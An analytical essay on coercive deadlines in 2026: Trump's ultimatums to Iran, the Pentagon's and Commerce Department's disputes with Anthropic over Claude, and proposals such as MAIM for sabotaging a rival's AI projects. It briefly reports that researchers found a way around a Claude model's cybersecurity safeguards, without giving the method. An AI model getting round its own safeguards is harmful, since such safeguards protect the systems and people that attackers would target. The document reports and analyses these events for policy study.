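The Europeans were willing to wait for up to six months if Iran gave UN nuclear inspectors access again, addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium, and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had cut back its cooperation with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, but the agency could no longer check where that uranium was.

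On 29 August Britain's ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward, called the conditions fair and realistic and said that Iran had not met them. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, replied that they belonged at the end of a negotiation, not at the beginning, and that the Europeans knew Iran could not meet them.

Britain, France and Germany may well have expected Iran to refuse, but they had good reason to want it to accept. An extension would have brought the inspectors back and kept snapback available after October. Iran had reason to distrust the third condition, renewed talks with Washington, because Israel had attacked in June, two days before a scheduled round of those talks.

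On 9 September Iran agreed with the agency in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but it did not satisfy the Europeans about its uranium or talks with the United States. On 26 September Russia and China proposed giving Iran the six-month extension without those conditions, but only four of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The sanctions returned the next day, and Iran later declared the Cairo arrangement void.

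The sanctions the Europeans had threatened returned automatically, without another European decision. But to carry out his threats the following spring, President Donald Trump would have had to order an attack each time a deadline ran out.

### Forty-eight hours to open a strait

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 21 March Trump gave Iran 48 hours to open the strait fully. He wrote that if it did not, the United States would "obliterate" Iran's power plants, starting with the biggest.

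Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants barely a day after he had talked about "winding down" the war, according to Reuters' *Trump issues Hormuz ultimatum, threatens to ‘obliterate’ Iran’s power plants*. Iran answered that if he carried out the threat, it would attack American infrastructure in the region, including energy facilities in the Gulf.

Trump's post met George's definition of an ultimatum. He postponed the strikes twice in the next five days, the second time until 8 p.m. on 6 April. On 30 March he added oil wells, the oil terminal on Kharg Island and possibly desalination plants to his list of targets. On 5 April he extended the deadline by one more day.

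On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Iran told the Pakistani mediators that it was breaking off the ceasefire talks. Less than two hours before his deadline, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on condition that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accepted. But ships still could not pass freely. Face-to-face talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports.

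*Iran war*, an ABC News chronology (Chang, 2026), reports that on 20 April Trump called another extension "highly unlikely". He announced one the next day, this time without an end date.

The table continues the account to early December. Its main sources are two AP chronologies, Bedayn's *3 times Trump has given Iran deadlines and then delayed them* (2026) and Lidman's *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* (2026), and the Trump posts quoted in a later ABC article, also called *Iran war* (Fishel and Chang, 2026).

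| Announced | Condition and time limit | Trump's reason for delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Iran opens the strait within 48 hours | Productive talks | He postponed the strikes 12 hours before the deadline |
| 23 March | Talks succeed during a five-day pause | A request from Iran's government | On 26 March he extended the pause to 6 April |
| 26 March | Iran makes a deal or opens the strait by 6 April | None given | On 5 April he added a day |
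| 5 April | The same, by 8 p.m. on 7 April | Iran's ten-point proposal was "workable" | He announced a two-week ceasefire |
| 7 April | Iran opens the strait at once, and both sides finish an agreement in two weeks | A request from Pakistan, and divisions in Iran's government | On 21 April he extended the ceasefire indefinitely |
| 21 April | Iran submits a unified proposal, with no date | None needed | American forces fired on Iranian tankers on 8 May |
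| 17 May | Iran makes a deal quickly; Trump had planned an attack for 19 May | A request from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | He put the attack off, but American strikes resumed by 27 May |
| 11 June | No clear condition; heavy strikes "tonight" | A breakthrough in the talks | He called off the strikes within hours and signed a memorandum on 17 June |
| 17 June | Both sides reach a final nuclear deal in 60 days | He refused to extend it | American strikes resumed on 7 July, and the 60 days ended without a deal |
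| 1 August | No clear condition; the United States would hit Iran "very hard" | Allies in the region had the outline of a deal | He cancelled the strikes, subject to a rapid deal that did not follow |
| 19 November | No condition; a decision after the new year | "We've got time" | Still undecided in early December |

Most of the early entries repeat one demand with a new date, so they are not staged conditional demands in the full sense. The ceasefire of 7 April came closer, because Iran had to open the strait first and the two sides would then settle the rest. The memorandum of 17 June also came closer. It called for a permanent end to hostilities and an open strait, and deferred Iran's nuclear programme to the following 60 days.

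### What the extra time was for

When Trump extended a deadline, he usually said that someone had asked him to wait. On 26 March he said the Iranian government had asked, but the only evidence of this request is his own post. Three days earlier an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards had denied any negotiations with him, and the foreign ministry said it was only reviewing American proposals received through mediators. Rising (2026), reporting for AP on the day of the extension, described the two governments as at an impasse and hardening their positions, while Trump said the talks were going "very well".

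According to Axios' *Trump threatens Iran with "hell" if Hormuz strait isn't open* (2026), the United States and Iran negotiated indirectly through Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey during the ten-day extension.

Pakistan achieved the most with the extra time. It delivered a fifteen-point American plan to Tehran on 25 March, proposed a two-phase ceasefire on 5 April, and passed on Iran's ten-point reply. It could not have done any of this within the original 48 hours. But Washington reportedly pressed Pakistan in early April to arrange a temporary ceasefire. If so, Pakistan's requests for delay were partly what the United States wanted, and they would have made it easier for Trump to wait without seeming to retreat.

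The extensions also gave American reinforcements time to arrive. Marines and heavy landing craft were on their way when Trump issued the ultimatum, and thousands more troops were nearing the region when he extended it to 6 April. This timing doesn't make military preparation the likely reason for the delay, because Trump was threatening to bomb power plants, and American aircraft had already been bombing Iran for more than three weeks.

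The argument that Trump postponed the strikes to calm markets rests largely on timing. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, told Reuters that the ultimatum had put a "48-hour ticking time bomb" over the markets, and predicted that unless Trump backed down, share prices would plunge on Monday and oil would rise sharply. Trump postponed the strikes on Monday morning, Washington time, but did not mention markets. Any relief did not last. In mid-May the latest American inflation figures were the worst in three years, mainly because the closure of the strait had made fuel more expensive.

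Each delay also spared Trump from carrying out a threat that could easily have made his problem worse. Iran had promised to answer an attack on its power plants by hitting energy facilities across the Gulf, whose oil he wanted to get through the strait. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that international law forbids attacks on civilian infrastructure. The war was also unpopular at home. No private record yet shows how Trump weighed these concerns, but avoiding the attack is the one benefit he got from every extension, whatever the mediators achieved.

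There is also no good evidence that he wanted Iran to refuse. On 30 March he wrote that a deal would "probably" come shortly. If Iran had given in early over the strait, he would have had lower oil prices and a victory to announce, so he probably meant these demands but did not want to enforce them.

### Fighting during the pauses

The delays in March covered only power plants and other energy targets. The rest of the bombing continued until the ceasefire of 7 April. After that, the United States stopped its large attacks but kept up the blockade until 18 June, including during the extension that Trump called indefinite.

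On 8 May American forces disabled two Iranian tankers trying to get past the blockade. Later that month they shot down four Iranian attack drones near the strait and struck a ground control station in Bandar Abbas that was about to launch a fifth, according to American officials quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Details of that strike came out the same day Trump told his cabinet he was making headway towards a settlement.

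The June memorandum failed in a similar way. Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and on 7 July Trump launched new strikes while at a NATO summit in Ankara. The blockade resumed a week later. In July American forces bombed Iran for 13 days in a row, and Iran fired missiles and drones at countries that hosted American troops. Trump paused the strikes on 27 July, threatened new ones, and cancelled those on 1 August.

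The end of the 60 days made little difference. *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires* (Abdalla, 2026) described an impasse on 16 August. Trump then said that he would not extend the agreement (Benari, 2026, *Trump rules out extending Iran framework agreement*). This was the only time he openly let a negotiating period lapse, and no large attack followed. According to *Qatar seeks Iran talks as US doubles down on sanctions* (Geo News, 2026), both sides had halted their attacks by late August and Washington seemed to be moving from military to economic pressure.

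Trump therefore deferred less than his announcements suggested. He repeatedly put off the largest attack he had threatened, but smaller attacks and the blockade continued or soon resumed, so the Iranians had little reason to treat a pause as a concession.

### Did anyone still believe the deadlines?

One view is that Trump taught Iran to ignore him. By 21 April he had set five deadlines and overridden every one. Models of repeated ultimata and of audience costs both suggest that overriding deadlines should hurt a government. Iran's conduct is consistent with this view. It did not fully open the strait by any of the dates, and its ambassador to Pakistan wrote on 21 April that Iran would not negotiate "under Threat and Force". When Trump cancelled the strikes of 1 August, the Iranian defence minister said his country was "neither surprised nor passive".

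The opposing view is that nobody could safely assume Trump was bluffing, because he had attacked before. On 19 June 2025 the White House said that he would decide within two weeks whether to bomb Iran, and American bombers struck on 22 June. The Times of Israel's *Trump says he’s ‘not rushing’ into Iran strike, will wait until January* relays an Axios report that in February 2026, the day before the war began, Trump said he was undecided although he had already made up his mind. The strikes of May and July showed that he would use force again. Iran also signed the June memorandum six days after one of his threats, though he had called off the attack before it signed.

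Both views are partly right, because a deadline works only if the other side believes both that an attack may come and that whether it comes depends on what they do before the date. Using force supports the first belief. But Trump attacked in June 2025 with most of his two weeks still to run, and in 2026 while his government was negotiating. These attacks weaken the second belief, since they suggest that talking and complying may not help.

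Schelling's point about assurances applies here. Bedayn reports that Mojtaba Ferdousi Pour, the head of Iran's diplomatic mission in Cairo, said Iran no longer trusted the Trump administration after it had bombed the country twice during earlier rounds of talks. Iran would accept only an end to the war "with guarantees that we won't be attacked again". Because he took the danger of an attack seriously, he wanted more than another extension could give.

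Iran may also have learned which of Trump's threats to believe. The attacks that took place were serious, but the AP chronologies record nothing up to August that matches his promise to destroy every bridge and power plant in the country. An Iranian planner could reasonably have expected strikes on tankers, drone stations and military sites, and doubted that Trump would carry out his other threats.

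But Iran's refusals do not prove that it disbelieved Trump. Closing the strait was its best means of hurting the United States, and Iran might have kept the strait closed even if it had been certain that the power plants would be hit. Separating the two explanations would require a deadline that Trump enforced in full, or Iranian records of what the country's leaders expected on the evening of 7 April.

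### Waiting for January

In the autumn Trump stopped setting such dates. He had suggested that the crisis might reach a decisive point after the congressional elections of 3 November, and had said repeatedly that Iran might be more willing to make a deal by then. On 2 November he told Axios that there was "no rush", while pursuing both diplomacy and preparations for war (Ravid, 2026, *Trump to Axios*). His party then lost both houses of Congress, and he accepted that the war was one reason.

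On 19 November Trump moved the date again, saying he would talk about new strikes "after the beginning of the year" (Holland, 2026, *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year*). A few days later Fox News reported that he was leaning towards strikes if diplomacy failed. He complained that it was the Iranians who were stalling and called their negotiators "professional tap dancers" (Jaiswal, *Trump warns Iran of fresh attacks after New Year*).

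Waiting now did much less harm to the United States than it had in March. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* reports shipping data, cited by Reuters, showing that seven Gulf exporters loaded more than 83 percent of their pre-war volumes of oil and refined products during most of November. About two-thirds of Gulf oil shipments passed through the strait in American-protected convoys. Iran's consumer prices were 88.7 percent higher in October than a year earlier. The administration said the blockade and sanctions were working, which gave it a reason to wait that did not depend on any mediator.

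Waiting still had drawbacks. At least 18 crude oil tankers came under attack in November, one fewer than in October. Democrats had been trying to restrict money for the war and would control Congress from 3 January, so by postponing his decision Trump risked having less freedom to act on it.

According to an AP report relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat, officials from two Middle Eastern countries said that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had sought American approval to strike Iran around the beginning of December, and that the Trump administration had talked him out of it. Netanyahu's office called the report fake news. Trump said publicly that Israel should form a stable government before launching any strikes. He was trying to delay an ally's attack, as Eisenhower did in 1956, while still threatening one of his own.

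On 1 December he dropped the condition. "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form," he told reporters, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. If he meant it, there were no longer any terms Iran could accept to avert an attack. Iran had said it could reopen the strait within two days if Washington met seven conditions, including lifting the blockade and sanctions and releasing frozen Iranian assets.

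Delay now worked against Iran, and it too began to make threats about how long it would wait. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament and chief negotiator, said on 1 December that Iran did not intend to start a pre-emptive war but would "not remain in this situation indefinitely". He said that if Iran could not export oil, nobody else in the Gulf would either. The next day Ali Abdollahi, the armed forces' chief of staff, threatened to destroy the region's oil terminals if anyone attacked Iran's energy plants.

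Japan's leaders had reasoned in a similar way about their falling oil stocks in 1941, when they too faced no American deadline. Iran still had a channel for talks in December 2026 because Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating. A Qatari official quoted in The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) said all the parties were in contact about reviving the negotiations.

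## The US government and Anthropic, 2026: two disputes over the use of AI models

In 2026 the US government had two disputes with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two new Claude models because officials doubted their safeguards. These disputes are only partly like a crisis between states, because each was between a government and a company subject to that government's laws. Anthropic could refuse to sell, switch its models off or sue, and a judge could overrule the government. If talks failed, the two sides would turn to the courts and to other suppliers and customers rather than go to war.

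Both disputes were about *deployment*, which means putting an AI system to use where it affects the world, including releasing it to users. The Pentagon set a single deadline, while the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in steps.

### Five o'clock on 27 February

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two prohibitions. This account, which neither side disputed, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

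Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, emailed each other draft contract language. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. Amodei argued publicly for limits in a long essay that month and in a newspaper interview in February.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply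 Claude without the limits.

This was an ultimatum in George's sense, but its two threats were hard to reconcile. Amodei called them "inherently contradictory" because one treated his company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The security-risk label also made refusing much more expensive. Without it, Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The company later told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 alone because of the label, though it had an interest in making the damage look large.

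Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the last hours before the deadline, Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon's "best and final" offer. A company spokesperson said that new wording received overnight was framed as a compromise but came with legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. Michael was meanwhile insulting Amodei on social media.

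At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. Within hours OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. American forces attacked Iran the next day.

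### Control and reliability

The Pentagon's main argument, pressed by Hegseth and Michael, was that the military should decide, within the law, how to use what it bought. The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. In a memorandum of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

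Some outsiders shared this concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier of vital AI creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful military uses, because a commander who depends on a model cannot renegotiate its terms of service during a battle.

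Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A model can combine location records, browsing histories and other data, each fairly harmless alone, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's limits on these two uses had been in place for about two years, during which government customers praised Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

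Outside critics objected mainly to the penalty. The government normally reserves such labels for companies from rival countries, such as China's Huawei. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that using one against a domestic company over a matter of principle was "quite escalatory and unprecedented". Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared being treated the same way without any findings or process.

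The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude. According to the evidence before Lin, the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, so its two limits were purely contractual. The government's stronger point is that Anthropic could in principle train a new version to refuse military tasks before delivering it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and in 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. However, the Pentagon tests every new model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in its official record to explain why those tests would miss such a change.

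### Did the Pentagon want a refusal?

By the afternoon of 27 February the government knew Anthropic's answer, because Amodei had published it the day before. Trump's early announcement shows impatience, but there is no direct evidence of what officials expected when Hegseth set the deadline on the 24th.

Several facts suggest that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept. Hegseth had ordered the same clause for every AI contract, and he admired the product. His threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if he wanted Claude. The strongest evidence is that Michael kept negotiating after the deadline, which an official who only wanted a pretext would hardly have done. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and that he was running out of time. By contrast, Berchtold refused in July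 1914 to extend his deadline by even a few days.

There is weak evidence, however, that Hegseth would have penalized Anthropic even if Amodei had accepted the terms on 27 February. During the lawsuit, government lawyers wrote that whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could still secretly alter Claude in advance to reflect its own moral judgments. Lin read this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. If she is right, Anthropic had no real choice, which is Schelling's problem of assurances in an extreme form. But the lawyers were writing months later to defend a decision that others had already made, and they also pointed out that the penalties came only after Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions.

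Lin concluded that the government was negotiating a contract while also making a public example of a company that had criticised it. She thought officials might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it. Michael did both himself, writing the memorandum that called Anthropic hostile two days before he sent his hopeful email.

On this account, a refusal had some value to the government because it allowed officials to make an example of Anthropic, partly for other AI companies to see. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed an open letter accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. The demand was probably sincere, but officials were ready to use a refusal.

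### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | On 26 March Lin suspended the label and both bans | On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the label |
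| Main ruling | On 27 August Lin found for Anthropic on most claims | On 25 September the judges found for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

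The judges in Washington gave more weight to the war. In April they balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer answered at the May hearing that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

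In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He and Judge Neomi Rao accepted that the company might have noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

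The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary before the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,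 thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The order of 12 June

By June Anthropic was working with other parts of the government on the security of advanced AI. On 9 June it released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

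Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once, and the company switched off both versions for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips and other hardware.

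Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Because the order came in a private letter, the government's reasoning is known mainly through Anthropic and the press, but its caution is understandable. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were weaker than the company believed, attackers anywhere could have used Fable 5 while experts were still investigating.

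Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It later said its tests showed that weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results that had worried officials. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order also raised legal questions about whether the government can use export controls to regulate access to AI models at all.

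The company nevertheless trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. These figures come from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. The company also says that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered them extraordinarily strong.

The government then relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

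In a letter of 30 June quoted by Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, writes that Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity.

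Anthropic's list of commitments is longer. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

These promises went well beyond repairing one weakness. Before it lifted the order, the government had obtained part of what Schelling calls a second mile, a further concession beyond the original demand. But Anthropic may not have found the promises hard to accept. It had worked with officials on testing models before release for nearly two years, and it presented several of the promises as its own proposals.

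Nothing suggests that officials expected Anthropic to refuse. The order applied from the first day, and the company had to satisfy the government to get it lifted, so it was not a demand with a deadline. Officials had reason to want the delay it created, because they could hold back the deployment while they and Anthropic examined the weakness, without first deciding whether to restrict the models permanently.

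### GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to a staged release of its next model before the model reached the public. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 was partially released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.6 Sol would first go to selected partners as a preview. The government had asked for the limited preview and approved the partners. OpenAI would make the model more widely available later.

Altman described this as a request, while Ghaffary and Eastland write that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration. Both may be accurate. Two weeks earlier the government had shown that it could force a company to withdraw a model days after launch, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a slower release. The government also had legal power over OpenAI that it would not have over a laboratory in another country.

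For OpenAI, a limited first release was probably much less disruptive than a shutdown like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers without warning. OpenAI could tell customers in advance what to expect, and nobody would lose a model they had started to rely on.

### A single deadline and relief in steps

The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, while the February dispute was still in court almost nine months after the deadline. The steps may have helped in June, but that dispute was also easier to settle for other reasons.

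In February the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, and Anthropic believed that two of them were essential. They also disagreed about who should decide what the military does with Claude, which no test could settle. In June the two sides wanted much the same thing. Anthropic had built the safeguards itself and did not object in principle to strengthening them. The government's concern was also specific enough to test, so Anthropic could show that it had fixed the problem.

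Meeting the government's concerns in June also took time, whereas accepting the Pentagon's terms had required only a signature. Anthropic had to study the report, train a filter and let officials check it, and it could hardly have done this in the three days that Hegseth allowed in February. A deadline that short would have caused the same difficulty as Kerry's demand that Syria hand over its chemical weapons within a week.

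More stages could still have helped in February. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic wanted to forbid, so the two sides could have agreed on everything else and postponed the decision on those two uses for six months or a year. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a settlement like this was possible. But Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause for every contract, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. He had also publicly called the decision final, so any later compromise would have looked like a retreat.

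Waiting also had different consequences in the two disputes. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and from 12 June it could not sell access to its most capable public model. It therefore had strong reasons to satisfy the government quickly. In February the Pentagon could turn to two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and xAI, which had both agreed to allow all lawful uses. The six-month phase-out let it keep using Claude while it switched. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that it was odd to require the company to keep supplying the military while forbidding other contractors to use its products.

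The June talks were also quieter. The order came in a private letter, and Anthropic's executives negotiated directly with Lutnick and other officials. The shutdown was public, but neither side had publicly committed to a position that would be hard to abandon.

The partial release of 26 June could have served as a trial, because the government let a limited number of American organisations regain access first and could have stopped there if something had gone wrong. But it lifted the remaining controls only four days later, and there is no evidence that officials used those days to decide whether to do so. They may have found it easier to approve known American users than the general public.

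## If one state objects to another's AI deployment

In June 2026 the US government could force Anthropic to withdraw two models because the company was subject to American law. A government that feared a model in another country would not have that power. It could only make a demand of the other government and back it with a threat. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have publicly demanded that another hold back an AI model, so such a crisis is still hypothetical.

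A few disputes have come close. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry told the United States to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" against Chinese AI firms, and said it would take necessary measures if American actions harmed China's interests. The demand carried a vague threat, but it concerned sanctions, not the release of a model. American limits on selling advanced chips to China slow Chinese development, but they don't come with a demand that Beijing hold anything back.

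Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown that would include China, while asking Washington to keep its chip restrictions. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fearmongering", and that President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

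### The rival AI deployment problem

The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield describes a hypothetical government that has convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75 percent chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears that this will threaten its values or interests. Belfield calls the question of how the government should respond the "rival AI deployment problem".

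He defines deployment broadly, as any use that affects the world materially, economically or politically. This includes releasing a system and acting on its recommendations while it stays inside a closed laboratory. He also counts starting a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, if the run is likely to produce advanced AI.

The first possible response is acquiescence. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were acquiring the atomic bomb, or later the hydrogen bomb. Acquiescence avoids a conflict, but the rival may then deploy its system with poor safety precautions or for purposes that other states cannot accept. Belfield thinks a great power is unlikely to acquiesce.

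The second is an agreement before deployment. Belfield suggests it could have two main clauses. Under the first, the rival would not deploy the system until it could prove the system was aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals its makers intended. Under the second, the states would agree on what the system was for. He expects the first clause to be easier, because almost nobody wants an AI that escapes human control. Medical research would be an uncontroversial use, but research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and even an AI meant to prevent global catastrophes might need a degree of surveillance that other states would resent. Each side would also have to believe that the other was keeping the agreement.

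The third response is coercion, through sanctions, clandestine operations such as cyberattacks, or military threats. Iran faced all of these over its nuclear programme. Belfield thinks sanctions and sabotage would be more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it, and that any of these measures could escalate. He concludes that an agreement may be the least bad option, and that very careful threats might help bring a rival back to negotiations. A staged conditional demand would try to combine an agreement with such threats.

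Some of Belfield's assumptions make the problem more acute than it may turn out to be. He imagines a single system that arrives suddenly, controlled by a state whose rivals know how much progress it has made. But he considers gradual progress more plausible. If progress is gradual, there may be no obvious moment to object, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

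The best-known proposal for coercion is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. It argues that a state close to building *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger its rivals. The state could use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

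Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as insiders tampering with training data or hackers making chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities.

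Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also point out that a state able to sabotage a project has leverage to demand inspections. Without inspections, it must rely on spies to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or just serving customers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will accept verification to end it. In this respect MAIM is a form of deferral.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is deterrence only if the rival has not started. Once the project is under way, the threat becomes compellence, which in Schelling's account needs a demand and a deadline. A state that relies on covert sabotage communicates neither. The results of training runs are hard to predict even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the attack. But a government that thinks its training run failed by accident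 will probably just start another.

Barnett and Scher (2025) raise a more basic objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They argue that a standoff of this kind is stable only if rivals can see and sabotage each other's projects. Rivals can probably do both while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Each project's security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough to let foreign governments in. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level, or why it would want to.

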